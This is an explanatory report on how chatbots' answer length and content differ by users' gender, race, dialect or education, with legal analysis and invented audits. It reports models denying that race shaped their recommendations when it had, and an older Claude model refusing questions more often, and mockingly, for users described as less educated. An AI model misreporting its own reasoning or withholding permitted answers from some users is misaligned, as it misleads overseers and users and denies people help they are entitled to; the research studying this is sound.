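Feedback can also differ in tone more than in content. In *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2026) tested six models, including the newer GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Stating the writer's gender detectably changed the meaning of the feedback only for the GPT and Llama models. Their feedback was more controlling with female cues and left the writer more freedom to choose with male cues. That may affect how students see themselves, but a student who gets a controlling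 comment about missing evidence is still told that the evidence is missing.

### Financial advice of equal length

The clearest example of a difference that a word count would miss comes from India. For *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset*, Mahajan (2026) collected 31,734 answers from GPT-4o to the same request for financial advice, changing only the details of the invented person who needed it. The model also had to estimate the person's income, savings and other wealth before and after following the advice.

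When the researcher varied gender but gave no caste or district, answers for women averaged 348.3 words and answers for men 349.3, a difference that wasn't significant. Yet the model predicted that men would end up with 387,000 rupees on average, 47% more than the 264,000 it predicted for women.

Most of that gap came from the model's assumption that men already had 265,000 rupees and women 165,000, although the request gave no starting amounts. The projected gains were closer, at about 122,000 rupees for men and 98,000 for women. A few very large estimates also inflated the averages. The median final amount was 120,000 rupees for men and 100,000 for women, a gap of 20%.

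Mahajan also ran versions that stated the person's caste or home district. Comparing all three shows how poorly length tracks the gap in money:

| Details given besides gender | Pairs of answers | Extra words for men | Extra projected resources for men |
|---|---|---|---|
| No caste or district | 702 | 1.0 | 47% |
| Caste | 3,510 | 3.1 | 49% |
| District | 11,655 | 7.1 | 8% |

The answers that mentioned a district had the largest gap in length but by far the smallest gap in money, so an auditor who counted words would worry most about them. Mahajan attributes the smaller gap in money to the district information. But everyone in that version was 25, while the other versions included people up to 70, for whom the model's estimates were much larger. Age may therefore explain much of the change.

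These sums are the model's guesses rather than real gains or losses, so the advice itself matters more. In one example, a man got advice to save six months of expenses for emergencies, while a woman got advice to save at least three. Mahajan reports that men more often got advice about investing and building wealth, while women more often got advice about cautious saving, community groups and basic financial literacy.

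A model judge flagged bias in about 96% of the pairs, and human reviewers agreed with it in 97% of 200 cases. The 96% figure is hard to interpret because Mahajan had no control pairs of the same gender.

Simple keyword counts are more convincing because they show the direction of the difference. In the district version, 43% of answers to men mentioned riskier assets such as shares, compared with 34% of answers to women. When no caste or district was given, the gap was only four percentage points and could have been due to chance.

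Differences in content can be appropriate. The model mentioned government schemes in 74% of answers for people from Scheduled Tribes, a disadvantaged group in Indian law, but in only 34% of answers for people in the general category. Some Indian programs are reserved for disadvantaged groups, so this may have been useful. Cautious advice can also suit someone with few savings, but here it was based on the model's assumption that women had less.

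A newer model shows a similar gap. For *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026), about 1,000 American adults wrote their own requests for financial advice. The researchers took requests that didn't reveal the writer's gender and added a label such as "I am a man". GPT-5.2 recommended putting more money into diversified stock funds when the same request had a male label. The label accounted for about a third of the overall gap between the advice men and women received. Labels for race made essentially no difference. A word count would not detect this gap, because telling someone to put 60% of their savings into shares takes as many words as telling them to put in 70%.

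### Omissions that leave the user worse off

A shorter answer is worse when it leaves out something the user needs, doesn't already know and wouldn't think to ask about. Omitted steps and deadlines, such as the time limit for a billing complaint, are the clearest examples.

Warnings can matter even when most people won't need them. A cook who doesn't learn how hot fried chicken has to get will usually be fine, but may occasionally make the whole family ill. A warning counts as only one piece of information, so a chatbot could leave it out and still have a good average score for information.

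Missing options are harder to notice, for instance when a chatbot tells a woman about savings accounts but not stock funds. The answer doesn't have to list every option, but it should include those that someone in her position might reasonably choose. If the chatbot mentions an option to men who make the same request, that is good evidence that it belongs in her answer too.

Leaving out criticism does the most harm when the user asked for help improving something. A student can't fix a weakness that nobody points out, and praise may convince her that there is nothing to fix. Reasons also help when they let readers check an answer or apply it to a new case. If readers can't check the reasons, a longer explanation may only make them trust a wrong answer more.

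Users seldom lose much when a chatbot cuts repetition or courtesies, although someone writing about a death in the family may value a kind sentence more than another fact.

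## Whether the difference follows the person or the request

If a chatbot tells Daniel how to appeal against a phone bill but doesn't tell Danielle, it may have responded to her name, or she may have written a different message. In the first case, which we can call the identity route, a cue about who someone is changes the answer to an identical request. In the second, the wording route, groups write differently on average, and the chatbot matches the style of each message. Danielle misses the same information either way, but the route affects whether the chatbot discriminated against her and how the company could fix the problem.

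### Telling the two routes apart

A test that changes only a name, like OpenAI's, can't detect the wording route, because both users in each pair send exactly the same words. To see both routes, researchers have to vary the name and the wording separately. Here are invented average lengths for answers to billing questions that men and women wrote, with every message sent under both names:

| Who wrote the messages | Answers to "Daniel" | Answers to "Danielle" |
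|---|---|---|
| Men | 180 words | 176 words |
| Women | 150 words | 146 words |

Changing only the name on a request produces a gap of 4 words in answer length. But with requests they wrote themselves, men would get answers averaging 180 words and women 146. Of that 34-word gap, 30 words come from how they wrote their requests.

Choukhmane and colleagues used this design when they added gender and race labels at random to people's own requests for financial advice. They also replaced details such as age and income with those of simulated people, and compared requests only between people in similar circumstances. The results therefore don't simply reflect women in the sample having less money. These are the effects on the share of savings that GPT-5.2 recommended putting into diversified stock funds, in percentage points:

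| Comparison | Effect of who wrote the request | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | −0.96 | −0.54 |
| Black and white people | +0.66 | +0.03 |
| Asian and white people | −0.65 | −0.16 |

Both the person's gender and the request itself contributed to the gap between women and men. An audit that changed only the race labels would have shown no clear difference, but requests written by Black, Asian and white participants led to different advice.

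Some of the wording effect may just reflect differences in what people asked. Women more often mentioned debt and safe options such as certificates of deposit, while men more often asked about stocks and investment strategies. Choukhmane and colleagues also note that a blunt statement such as "I am Black" may trigger safeguards that a name or a dialect would not. They limited answers to 200 words, so their results can't show how much wording and stated identity each contribute to gaps in length.

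### When the answer depends on who is asking

Some of the clearest evidence for the identity route comes from a study of recommendations, *Stereotype or Personalization?* (2024). Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues sent seven chatbots about 120,000 requests for help choosing an American university or a neighborhood in New York, Los Angeles or Chicago. Some of the invented users stated their race, for example by adding "keep in mind, I am Black". Others mentioned an interest or organization that models associate with a race, or wrote in a dialect. The researchers then looked up the racial makeup of every place the chatbots recommended.

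When users stated their race or mentioned something associated with it, the recommendations shifted towards places where more people shared that race. Dialect alone had little effect. The researchers then asked the models whether race had influenced their recommendations. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this was the average share of residents in the recommended neighborhoods who were of the user's race:

| User | No sign of race in the request | Model denied that race had an influence | Model admitted that it had |
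|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 12.5% | 17.1% | 36.5% |
| Hispanic | 32.6% | 38.7% | 47.2% |
| Asian | 9.9% | 12.9% | 17.5% |
| White | 42.6% | 42.4% | 50.0% |

The model recommended neighborhoods with over a third more Black residents to Black users than to users who gave no sign of race, even when it denied that race had influenced its recommendations. Kantharuban and colleagues found that every model they tested sometimes denied an influence that was there, so users can't rely on a chatbot's own account of whether it is tailoring its answers.

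Tailoring is sometimes welcome. A Black student who mentions her race may want to hear about historically Black universities, and a model that ignored her race could serve her badly. White users got much the same recommendations whether or not they revealed their race, so the models' default recommendations already resembled those for white users. Kantharuban and colleagues conclude that models should use a person's identity only when the person wants them to, and should say when they do.

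Models can also infer a user's demographic group from the topics they discuss. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) scripted 14,000 conversations in which users asked three small open models for advice about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. They trained a probe, a small program that reads one piece of information from a model's internal numbers, to detect which group the model had inferred. After six rounds on stereotypically Asian topics, the probe for Gemma 2 classified the user as Asian in 99% of conversations, compared with 7% after neutral topics.

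Some guesses overrode what users had said about themselves. When a user stated one gender and then discussed interests associated with another, the probe for Llama 3.1 gave the wrong gender up to 39% of the time. In the researchers' example, a man who talks about clothing design is taken for a woman.

The probes may overstate how much such guesses matter. The researchers took each reading by inserting the words "I think the gender of this user is" (or race, or age), which could have prompted a guess the model would not otherwise have made. Visible answers changed less. When users had stated their gender, only Gemma consistently mentioned the stereotyped gender more often, by 8 to 26 percentage points.

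Neplenbroek and colleagues limited answers to 100 tokens, so they couldn't study length. But they cite a 2024 paper by Yida Chen and colleagues as evidence that users get longer and more detailed answers when a model infers that they are men. If that holds for current chatbots, inferred gender could affect length more than a stored name did in OpenAI's study, where the effect was tiny.

Older models sometimes withheld the answer altogether. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 on 1,817 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a short description of the user. On questions about common misconceptions, all three models were less accurate when the description suggested little education or poor English. On science questions, GPT-4's drops in accuracy were small enough to be due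 to chance.

Claude refused to answer almost 11% of questions when the user was described as both less educated and a non-native speaker, compared with 3.6% when there was no description of the user. About 44% of its refusals to less educated users were condescending or mocking. In one, it told a user that the question "seems outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". The model was adapting to the user, but it used a description to judge what the user could understand.

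These results are now mainly of historical interest, because developers have replaced all three models several times. The researchers also acknowledge that the descriptions were exaggerated, and few real users introduce themselves with a biography before asking a science question. But a chatbot that stores facts about its users may have much the same information.

### Stating an identity and sounding like it

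Users can reveal their background by stating it or by writing in a dialect, and models may respond differently to each. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, compared the two using 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia. They asked two small open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, for a one-sentence response to each opening. Some prompts described the user as a Black, white or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. Others omitted the description and gave the instruction in African American English or in Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore.

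Gemma failed to answer 7.5 percentage points more often when the user said he was Black than when he said he was white. When the user didn't describe himself, the failure rate for instructions in African American English differed from the rate for standard English by only 0.6 points. Users who said they were Singaporean got slightly fewer refusals than those who said they were white, and Qwen never refused any user.

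Haq and Saldías call all these failures refusals, but only 38 of the 1,743 were outright refusals. In most of the rest, Gemma's reply was something like a request for the full prompt, which is understandable when the prompt is half a sentence. A user could usually have got an answer by writing again. Having to do so is still a small burden, and the same half-sentence led to it more often when the user said he was Black.

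When Gemma and Qwen did answer, the differences in quality were very small. The researchers scored how closely each response matched the meaning of the original Wikipedia text, with 1 being a perfect match. Stating a Black or Singaporean identity lowered the score by less than 0.01. Similarity to Wikipedia is only a rough sign of a good answer.

The comparison between Black and white users is more reliable than the one between stated identity and dialect. Only the prompts that stated an identity gave the user's job, so the two sets differed in more than how they conveyed race. Each dialect also had only one wording of the instruction, and another wording might have had a different effect.

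### When the answer depends on how people write

People who write entire questions in African American English can get worse answers of the same length. For *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite more than 4,000 test questions in this dialect, then asked seven models to explain and answer both versions. The explanations had to be in standard English and under 400 words.

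On the 2,850 questions about academic subjects, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 71.8% when the questions were in African American English. All seven models also wrote simpler explanations for the dialect versions. The reading ease score of GPT-4's explanations rose from 40.5 to 48.5, where higher means easier.

The average length of GPT-4's explanations differed by less than 1%. Only two models had a significant difference in length, and both wrote slightly more for African American English.

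Part of the loss in accuracy may come from the rewriting. The researchers translated a sample of the questions back into standard English and found that about 6% had changed in meaning. For example, a question about which statement was true came back as one about which was significant. Even if GPT-4 got every altered question wrong, that would explain only about half of its 10.7-point loss.

Van Koevering and Field looked at subtler differences in style. They took 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters and had GPT-4 write two versions of each. One version used features that linguists have found more often in women's writing, such as "maybe", "isn't it?", "lovely" and "we". The other was direct and used "I". Four models then wrote the requested documents.

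Requests written in the style associated with women generally led to plainer, less formal documents. The paper's abstract also describes these documents as shorter, but word counts differed significantly in only one of twelve combinations of model and document type, GPT-4's emails. The effect is probably weaker in ordinary use, because the rewritten requests were full of features of that style, whereas only about 5% of full-sentence prompts in one large collection of real chats contained a hedge such as "maybe".

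The requests in the style associated with women had at least seven times as many politeness markers as the others, yet the resulting documents were no more polite, so the models weren't simply copying the user's style. Van Koevering and Field also found that a small Llama model encoded writing style in nearly the same places as the gender of a name. They suggest that models may treat style as a sign of gender. If so, the difference can follow both the request and the person, because a model can infer something about the user from the wording and change its answer as a result.

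Length itself offers a simpler way for groups to get different answers. Kooti, Aiello and colleagues (2015), in *Evolution of Conversations in the Age of Email Overload*, studied emails between two million Yahoo users and found that older people wrote longer replies. Imagine a chatbot that gives everyone 80 words plus two more for each word in their message. If people wrote to it at the same length as they replied to emails, they would get these answers:

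| Group | Median email reply | Chatbot's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Teenagers | 17 words | 114 words |
| Aged 20 to 35 | 21 words | 122 words |
| Aged 36 to 50 | 31 words | 142 words |
| Aged 51 and over | 40 words | 160 words |
| Men | 28 words | 136 words |
| Women | 30 words | 140 words |

The chatbot would write 46 more words for the oldest group than for teenagers, even without knowing anyone's age. A test that sent identical messages and changed only the stated age would find no gap.

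Real models probably follow the length of a message more loosely than this. In Van Koevering and Field's study, the length of a request explained only 7% of the variation in the length of GPT-4's emails and 19% of the variation in the length of its job applications. The simulated cooking assistants wrote much more for engaged users than for terse ones, but this was partly because engaged users asked more questions.

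The email data also cover only what people write, not what they want to read. The median reply was 20 words on a phone and 60 on a desktop computer. Someone who types a short question because they are on a phone might still want a full answer.

Matching answers to the way people ask can also pass on a disadvantage they already have. Choukhmane and colleagues gave participants a five-question test of financial knowledge, then simulated what would happen to people who followed GPT-5.2's advice for decades. Advice based on requests from participants who got at least one question wrong led to 4.1% less wealth at age 60, mainly because less money went into stocks. People who know less about a subject may not know what to ask, and a model that sticks closely to their question won't make up for that.

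### How much a group average says about one person

A chatbot that shortens Danielle's answers because women supposedly prefer brevity is guessing what she wants or needs from the average for women. This is called statistical inference from group, and it is often wrong about individuals even when the average is right.

Suppose that the answer length people prefer follows a bell curve in each of two groups, with a standard deviation of 100 words, and that the averages are 30 words apart. The groups then differ by 0.3 standard deviations, and the midpoint between them is 15 words above the average of the group that prefers shorter answers. The share of that group who want more than the midpoint is:

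1 − Φ(0.15) ≈ 0.44

Φ(0.15) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point 0.15 standard deviations above its average. So 44% of the people in the group that prefers shorter answers still want more than the midpoint. If the chatbot gives these people their group's average length, their answers move further from what they want.

We can also ask how much better the answers fit if the chatbot knows everyone's group. If everyone gets the midpoint, answers miss the preferred length by 80.7 words on average. If each group gets its own average, they miss by 79.8, an improvement of less than one word. Larger differences between groups would make the guess more useful:

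| Distance between group averages | Share of the shorter-preferring group who want more than the midpoint | Average improvement in fit from knowing the group |
|---|---|---|
| 30 words | 44% | 0.9 words |
| 50 words | 40% | 2.5 words |
| 100 words | 31% | 9.8 words |
| 200 words | 16% | 36.9 words |

These distances are assumptions, because there is little evidence about which groups prefer longer answers. A 200-word difference is more plausible between requests than between groups.

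The calculation also assumes that the chatbot's estimate of each group's average is accurate, but the chatbot may have learned a stereotype. Kantharuban and colleagues found that the neighborhoods Llama 3.1 70B recommended to users who said they were Black housed only 7.8% of the Black residents of the three cities. Even if all those users wanted to live near other Black people, the recommendations left out the neighborhoods where most Black residents lived.

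The law sometimes forbids treating individuals according to their group's average, even when the average is accurate. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), an employer made women pay more into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The US Supreme Court held that this was sex discrimination, since many individual women would not outlive the average man. The case was about employment, and US law on consumer services is less uniform, but the reasoning would apply equally well to a woman who wants a long answer if women on average preferred short ones.

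### The objection that people are individuals

Many people would object to an answer based on a group average even if it left them no worse off, because they want to be treated as individuals. In *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015), the legal philosopher Benjamin Eidelson argues that treating someone as an individual requires giving reasonable weight to evidence of how they have used their autonomy to shape their life, and not judging them in ways that belittle their ability to make their own choices.

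Eidelson's account applies readily to chatbots, though he didn't write about them. If Danielle has asked for more detail in five conversations, a chatbot that keeps giving her short answers because of her sex ignores evidence of her own choices. Claude's remark about a small village belittled the user's abilities. But Eidelson doesn't rule out all statistical guesses. If a chatbot has only Danielle's name, it has no evidence of her choices to ignore, so his account gives less reason to object.

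The philosopher Rima Basu argues in "The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs" (2019) that we can wrong people by what we believe about them. In one of her examples, a waiter expects a Black diner to tip badly because of statistics about Black diners. On her view, the waiter may wrong the diner even if the statistics are accurate. This would explain why a man who has told a chatbot his gender might resent being treated as a woman, even if the answer is good. Whether chatbots have beliefs is disputed, so the complaint may make more sense against a company that chooses to record guesses about users' gender.

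One reply is that every default is based on averages. Developers have to choose some answer length for new users, and they usually choose what most people in their tests preferred. Frederick Schauer argues in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that even evidence about an individual depends on generalizations. For example, Danielle's follow-up questions are evidence that she wants detail, but only because people who ask such questions usually do.

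Schauer is right that a chatbot can't avoid generalizing, but it can avoid generalizing by sex or race. A single default will suit some people badly, but it doesn't sort them by who they are. If groups differ by only 0.3 standard deviations, giving everyone the same default puts answers less than one word further, on average, from the length people want. Danielle also chose to write her follow-up questions and can change them, unlike her sex.

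A shared default still isn't neutral if it suits the majority best, as the recommendations that matched white users suggest. Learning from individuals is also hard. In *WikiPersonas*, Tang, Akyürek and colleagues (2025) had models infer the preferences of 50 famous people from examples of answers that GPT-4 judged each person would choose. A small model's descriptions scored 0.23 for word overlap with a reference description of the right person and 0.22 with a random person's. GPT-4 did only slightly better, at 0.29 and 0.26. Where chatbots can't yet reliably learn what a person wants, letting users choose a length is better than basing it on their demographic group.

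### Which differences count as discrimination

Giving someone a worse answer because of a protected trait is direct discrimination. Under the United Kingdom's Equality Act, this is true even if the model relied on an accurate average, though the Act makes an exception for age. Gemma failed more often to answer users who said they were Black, which fits this description, but needing an extra message is a small disadvantage. The Act also protects people who are wrongly believed to have a trait, so a man who got worse answers because a model classed him as a woman could complain too. Education isn't a protected trait, so users who got worse answers because they had little schooling would need another ground for complaint.

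When answers differ because of how requests are worded, the difference may be indirect discrimination, depending largely on whether the company can justify it. A company could probably justify giving short replies to short messages, since people who write briefly often want a brief reply. Wrong answers to questions in African American English would be much harder to justify, since nobody wants them and a simple change can reduce them. Zhou and colleagues cut GPT-4's loss of accuracy from 10.7 to 4.8 points just by adding instructions to the prompt, including one to respect different varieties of English.

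If a model guesses someone's sex from their writing style and gives a worse answer because of that guess, this is closer to direct discrimination, even though the model would pass a test that only swapped names. Outsiders would find this hard to prove because they can see the wording and the answer but not the guess.

A difference in answer length isn't wrong, whether it follows the person or the request, when it helps people or leaves out nothing they need. A 70-year-old who mentions her age when asking about exercise should get an answer that takes her age into account, even if it is longer than the answer a 30-year-old gets. A teenager who types five words to find out when a shop closes loses nothing if the answer is just as short.

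## How to judge a particular difference in length

If a company finds that its chatbot gives one group shorter answers than another, laws on unequal service offer some guidance on whether this is a problem, though legislators wrote most of them with shops, hotels and public offices in mind.

### Equal service in British and American law

Under section 29 of the *Equality Act 2010*, anyone who provides a service to the public, "for payment or not", must not discriminate by refusing the service, offering it on worse terms, ending it, or causing "any other detriment". According to the Act's official notes, the protection covers people while they receive a service as well as when they request it. A company therefore can't defend itself just by showing that its chatbot answered everybody.

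A woman complaining about a short answer would rely on section 29 together with section 13, on direct discrimination. She would have to show that she was treated less favourably because of her sex and that she suffered a detriment. In *Shamoon v Chief Constable of the Royal Ulster Constabulary* (2003), an employment case, the House of Lords held that a detriment is something a reasonable person might see as a disadvantage, and that an unjustified sense of grievance isn't enough. By that standard, leaving out the ombudsman would probably be a detriment. If the gap came from a rule that the chatbot applied to everyone, her claim would be for indirect discrimination under section 19 instead.

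The Act doesn't mention chatbots, but section 29 isn't limited to buildings or human staff. It therefore appears to cover both a company that offers a chatbot to the British public and a phone company that uses somebody else's model to answer its customers. A company with no presence in Britain might dispute whether the Act applies to it.

Some groups have more protection than others. The Act's rules on services don't protect people under 18 from age discrimination, so a chatbot may simplify its answers for a child. The *Equality Act 2010 handbook for advisers* (2020) explains that race includes nationality and ethnic or national origins. Language isn't a protected characteristic, but a British service that gave less information in Czech than in English could still face a claim of indirect race discrimination. The Act can require unequal lengths for disabled people, because service providers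 must make reasonable adjustments, which could mean shorter and plainer answers for someone with a learning disability.

The closest federal law in the United States is Title II of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. It entitles everyone to "full and equal enjoyment" of the services of any place of public accommodation, without discrimination by race, color, religion or national origin (U.S. Government Publishing Office, *Public Accommodations*, 2023). A court applying it to a short answer would ask whether a Black user could benefit from the service as fully as a white one. A shorter answer that keeps all the useful points arguably gives equal enjoyment, but one that leaves out an option doesn't. The British and American standards therefore lead to similar conclusions about differences in content.

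Title II covers much less. It doesn't prohibit sex discrimination, and it applies only to listed types of places, such as hotels, restaurants, gas stations, theaters and stadiums. In *Noah v. AOL Time Warner* (2003), a federal court in Virginia held that AOL's online chat rooms were not a place of public accommodation, and the same reasoning would exclude a standalone chatbot. A hotel's own chatbot might be covered because guests use it to get the hotel's services, but this argument is based on the wording of the law and isn't settled doctrine. A successful claimant gets only a court order to stop the practice, not damages.

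Title II lets states go further. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act covers sex as well as race and applies to all kinds of businesses, including online ones, as the state's Supreme Court confirmed in *White v. Square* (2019). But it generally requires intentional discrimination, so it would be hard to use against a gap that arose by accident in training.

### The European right to an explanation

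The European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions made using AI, which matters for texts about people, such as rejection letters. Under the official text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the right applies when an organization bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants or scores borrowers. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then demand that the organization that used the system, not the company that developed it, provide "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

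Article 86 doesn't cover ordinary questions about phone bills, and it sets no length. A 60-word letter could satisfy it, even if a 300-word letter that never named the main reason could fail. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view of an older data protection right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). It held that a person affected by an automated credit score was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation, and that providing a complex formula or describing every step in detail would not be enough.

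On paper, the right to an explanation in Article 86 is already in force. Most of the Act has applied since August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the main rules on high-risk systems in fields such as employment and credit to December 2, 2027. But the law firm White & Case notes in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that the delay is limited to Chapter III, which contains those rules. Article 86 is in Chapter IX.

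In practice, probably few people can use it yet. The rules that classify a system as high-risk are themselves in Chapter III. The Omnibus also exempts organizations using high-risk systems that were on the market before the Chapter III rules apply, unless the design later changes significantly. Read literally, this exempts every such system now in use, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Veldanda, writing before the postponement, expected full enforcement in August 2026 and relied mainly on Article 13. But that article is also in Chapter III and concerns the information developers give to organizations using their systems, not the explanations applicants receive.

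### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

Developers also publish their own rules for how models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which ranks instructions by authority. A model may set aside the lowest-ranked instructions, called guidelines, because of context or a user's history. It could therefore learn that someone likes brief answers and shorten them without being told to. But personalization "should never override any principles above the 'guideline' level". OpenAI also promises that ChatGPT users will have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information.

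According to the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the early 2025 version of the Model Spec included *Uphold fairness* among its top-level rules. The rule called for consistency between similar cases but allowed differences with a legitimate reason, such as a disability accommodation. The changes listed for August 18, 2026 in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) don't mention fairness or answer length.

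OpenAI encourages, but doesn't require, businesses that build on its models to follow its promises about personalization and safety information. It also acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that fairness requires people to "understand how and why AI is treating them the way it is". That is difficult with length because Danielle sees only her own answer, so the company or an outside auditor has to make the comparison for her.

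The constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 tells the model not to help a business discriminate illegally against its users. When someone's life is at risk, Claude should give basic safety information or point to emergency services, even if the business instructs otherwise. The constitution also treats needless caveats and unrequested moralizing as failures, so Anthropic doesn't assume that a longer answer is better. Both companies' rules protect some essential content and let the rest of an answer's length depend mostly on context.

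### Six questions to ask in order

None of these laws or company rules includes a method for assessing a measured gap. The following test is inferred from them and from the research on length, content and identity cues.

1. Is the gap larger than noise? An auditor needs the average signed difference with its margin of error, and same-group pairs to catch gaps that cancel out. If the gap is no larger than noise, there is no good evidence that the groups get different lengths. The auditor should still check the content, because an omission may hardly change the average length.
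2. Does useful content differ? Someone who knows the subject should list what a good answer has to include before anyone sees the answers. Graders who don't know which group received each answer can then check them against the list. If nothing useful is missing, the gap is one of style, and only the last question remains.
3. Does the difference follow an identity cue or the request? If it follows the cue, the company is treating people differently because of who they are and needs a strong reason, such as a medical one. If it follows the request, the company has to justify the way its chatbot responds to that kind of request.
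4. Did users choose it, and can they easily change it? If they asked for brevity and can undo the choice, a shorter answer is what they wanted. This doesn't excuse leaving out something they had no way of knowing about. If the chatbot guessed their preference, the company can't use choice as a defense.
5. What is at stake? A missing serving suggestion may not be worth fixing even if it affects one group 20 percentage points more often. A missing warning about a dangerous drug combination is worth fixing at a fraction of a point.
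6. Does the answer talk down to the reader? If it does, like the answer that advised a woman to have a man check her sums, the company should fix it however long or complete the answer is.

To answer the third question for real users, auditors may need data that European law treats as sensitive, such as users' ethnicity. The Omnibus now lets developers and organizations process such data when strictly necessary to detect or correct certain biases. It doesn't oblige anyone to look for bias, as the law firm Cuatrecasas points out in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Tests that swap invented names avoid the problem because they need no data about real people.

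### Two invented audits

Suppose two town councils, Ashby and Milton, use different chatbots to answer people whose housing benefit claims they have refused. Each council audits its chatbot with 400 pairs of answers. The two messages that produce each pair are identical except for the name, which suggests group A in one and group B in the other.

At Ashby, answers to group B are 20 words shorter on average. The differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 60 words, so the standard error of the average is 60 / √400, or 3 words. The 95% interval, a range of true gaps that fit the data reasonably well, is:

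20 ± 1.96 × 3 ≈ 14 to 26 words

This gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. But in every pair, the graders find the same useful points in both answers. The extra words for group A restate the question and repeat the council's opening hours.

At Milton, answers to group B are only 8 words shorter. With the same spread, the interval is 2 to 14 words. Here, however, the graders find a difference in how often the chatbot mentions the right to appeal:

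| | Answer to B mentions appeal | Answer to B omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to A mentions appeal | 292 pairs | 60 pairs |
| Answer to A omits it | 24 pairs | 24 pairs |

The chatbot leaves out the right to appeal in 48 answers to group A (12%) and 84 answers to group B (21%), a difference of 9 percentage points. Only pairs in which one answer mentions the right and the other omits it are evidence of a difference. There are 84 such pairs, and the omission is in group B's answer in 60 of them and in group A's in 24. If the name made no difference, we would expect about 42 of each. The margin of error is about 4.4 points, so the true difference is probably between 5 and 13 points.

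Milton's chatbot is worse, even though its gap in length is less than half of Ashby's. Suppose that 10,000 people in group B use each chatbot. At Ashby, each of them saves about five seconds of reading and learns just as much as people in group A. At Milton, 900 fewer of them learn that they can appeal than if the chatbot had treated them like group A. If a tenth of those 900 would have appealed, and four in ten of the appeals would have succeeded, 36 people lose a benefit they should have had. If each successful appeal is worth £2,000, the total loss is £72,000. That averages only about £7 per person in group B, but those 36 people bear all of it.

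A word count would have been a poor way to discover this. If explaining the right to appeal takes 30 words, leaving it out 9 percentage points more often shortens the average answer by only 2.7 words, less than half the margin of error for length in an audit of this size. The other 5.3 words of Milton's gap must come from something else, and slightly more padding in group B's answers might have eliminated the gap.

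The six questions therefore lead to different verdicts on Ashby and Milton. Ashby's gap is real, but the extra text in the longer answers contains nothing useful, so the council only needs to check that the shorter answers aren't cold or condescending. Milton's omission depends on the user's name, the users didn't choose it, and it can cost them money they need. If the names signaled race or sex, the omission would be a strong candidate for direct discrimination under the Equality Act.

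An individual claim against Milton would still be difficult. Of 84 people in group B who weren't told about appeals, we would expect 48 not to have been told even if the chatbot had treated them like group A. The name accounts for the other 36, or 43%, and nobody can tell which people they are. Section 136 of the Act may help, because once a claimant shows facts from which a court could infer discrimination, which an audit like Milton's could supply, the company has to prove that it didn't discriminate.

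A real audit would also find a less perfect match in content than Ashby's. If the answers in 84 of its pairs had differed on the right to appeal, but equally often in each direction, the audit could have ruled out only differences of more than about 4.5 percentage points. At that rate of disagreement, ruling out a difference of more than two points would take about 2,000 pairs.

### A recipe, a medical question and a job rejection

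A recipe is usually the easiest case. If a chatbot gives men 40 more words about the history of chili than it gives women, both can still cook the dish, and anyone curious about the history can ask. The company might still want to know why its model gives men more history. The difference is harmful, though, if the shorter version leaves out the warning that raw kidney beans are toxic and need proper boiling before they go into a slow cooker.

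With medical questions, an identity cue can be a good reason for a difference. Suppose Daniel and Danielle both ask whether they can take ibuprofen for back pain, and Danielle's answer is 25 words longer because it warns against taking the drug in later pregnancy. The chatbot adds the warning because of her sex, but the warning is useful to her and Daniel loses nothing. The Equality Act compares people whose circumstances aren't materially different, and the possibility of pregnancy is a material difference here. If the chatbot dropped the warning about stomach bleeding to make room for the one about pregnancy, Danielle's answer could be as long as Daniel's and still be worse. An auditor should therefore compare the answers warning by warning and treat even a small difference as serious.

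The hardest case is a letter explaining why an employer rejected a job applicant, because the applicant's preferences didn't shape it. A useful letter lists the requirements the applicant didn't meet and the evidence that was missing. Without this information, the applicant can't correct a mistake, prepare for the next application or judge whether to challenge the decision. Two equally long letters could differ in how much of this information they include.

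In Britain, such letters would fall under the rules on work rather than those on services, according to the official notes on *Part 3* of the Equality Act. In the European Union, an applicant might eventually be able to demand the main reasons under Article 86. But the Omnibus postponed the duty to tell people that an employer used a high-risk system on them, so many applicants won't know there is anything to ask for.

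### Equal length, minimum content or asking the user

The most obvious remedy is to give everyone answers of the same length. This is cheap, since a developer can set a target in the instructions, and anyone can check the result by counting words. Its main cost is that it corrects the wrong thing. Milton could close its gap by adding 8 words of good wishes to group B's answers. If it instead added a notice about appeals wherever one was missing, it would fix the problem and still fail an audit of length:

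| Change at Milton | Gap in length | Gap in mentioning appeals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 words | 9 points |
| 8 more words of good wishes for group B | 0 words | 9 points |
| A 30-word notice wherever it is missing | 5.3 words | 0 points |

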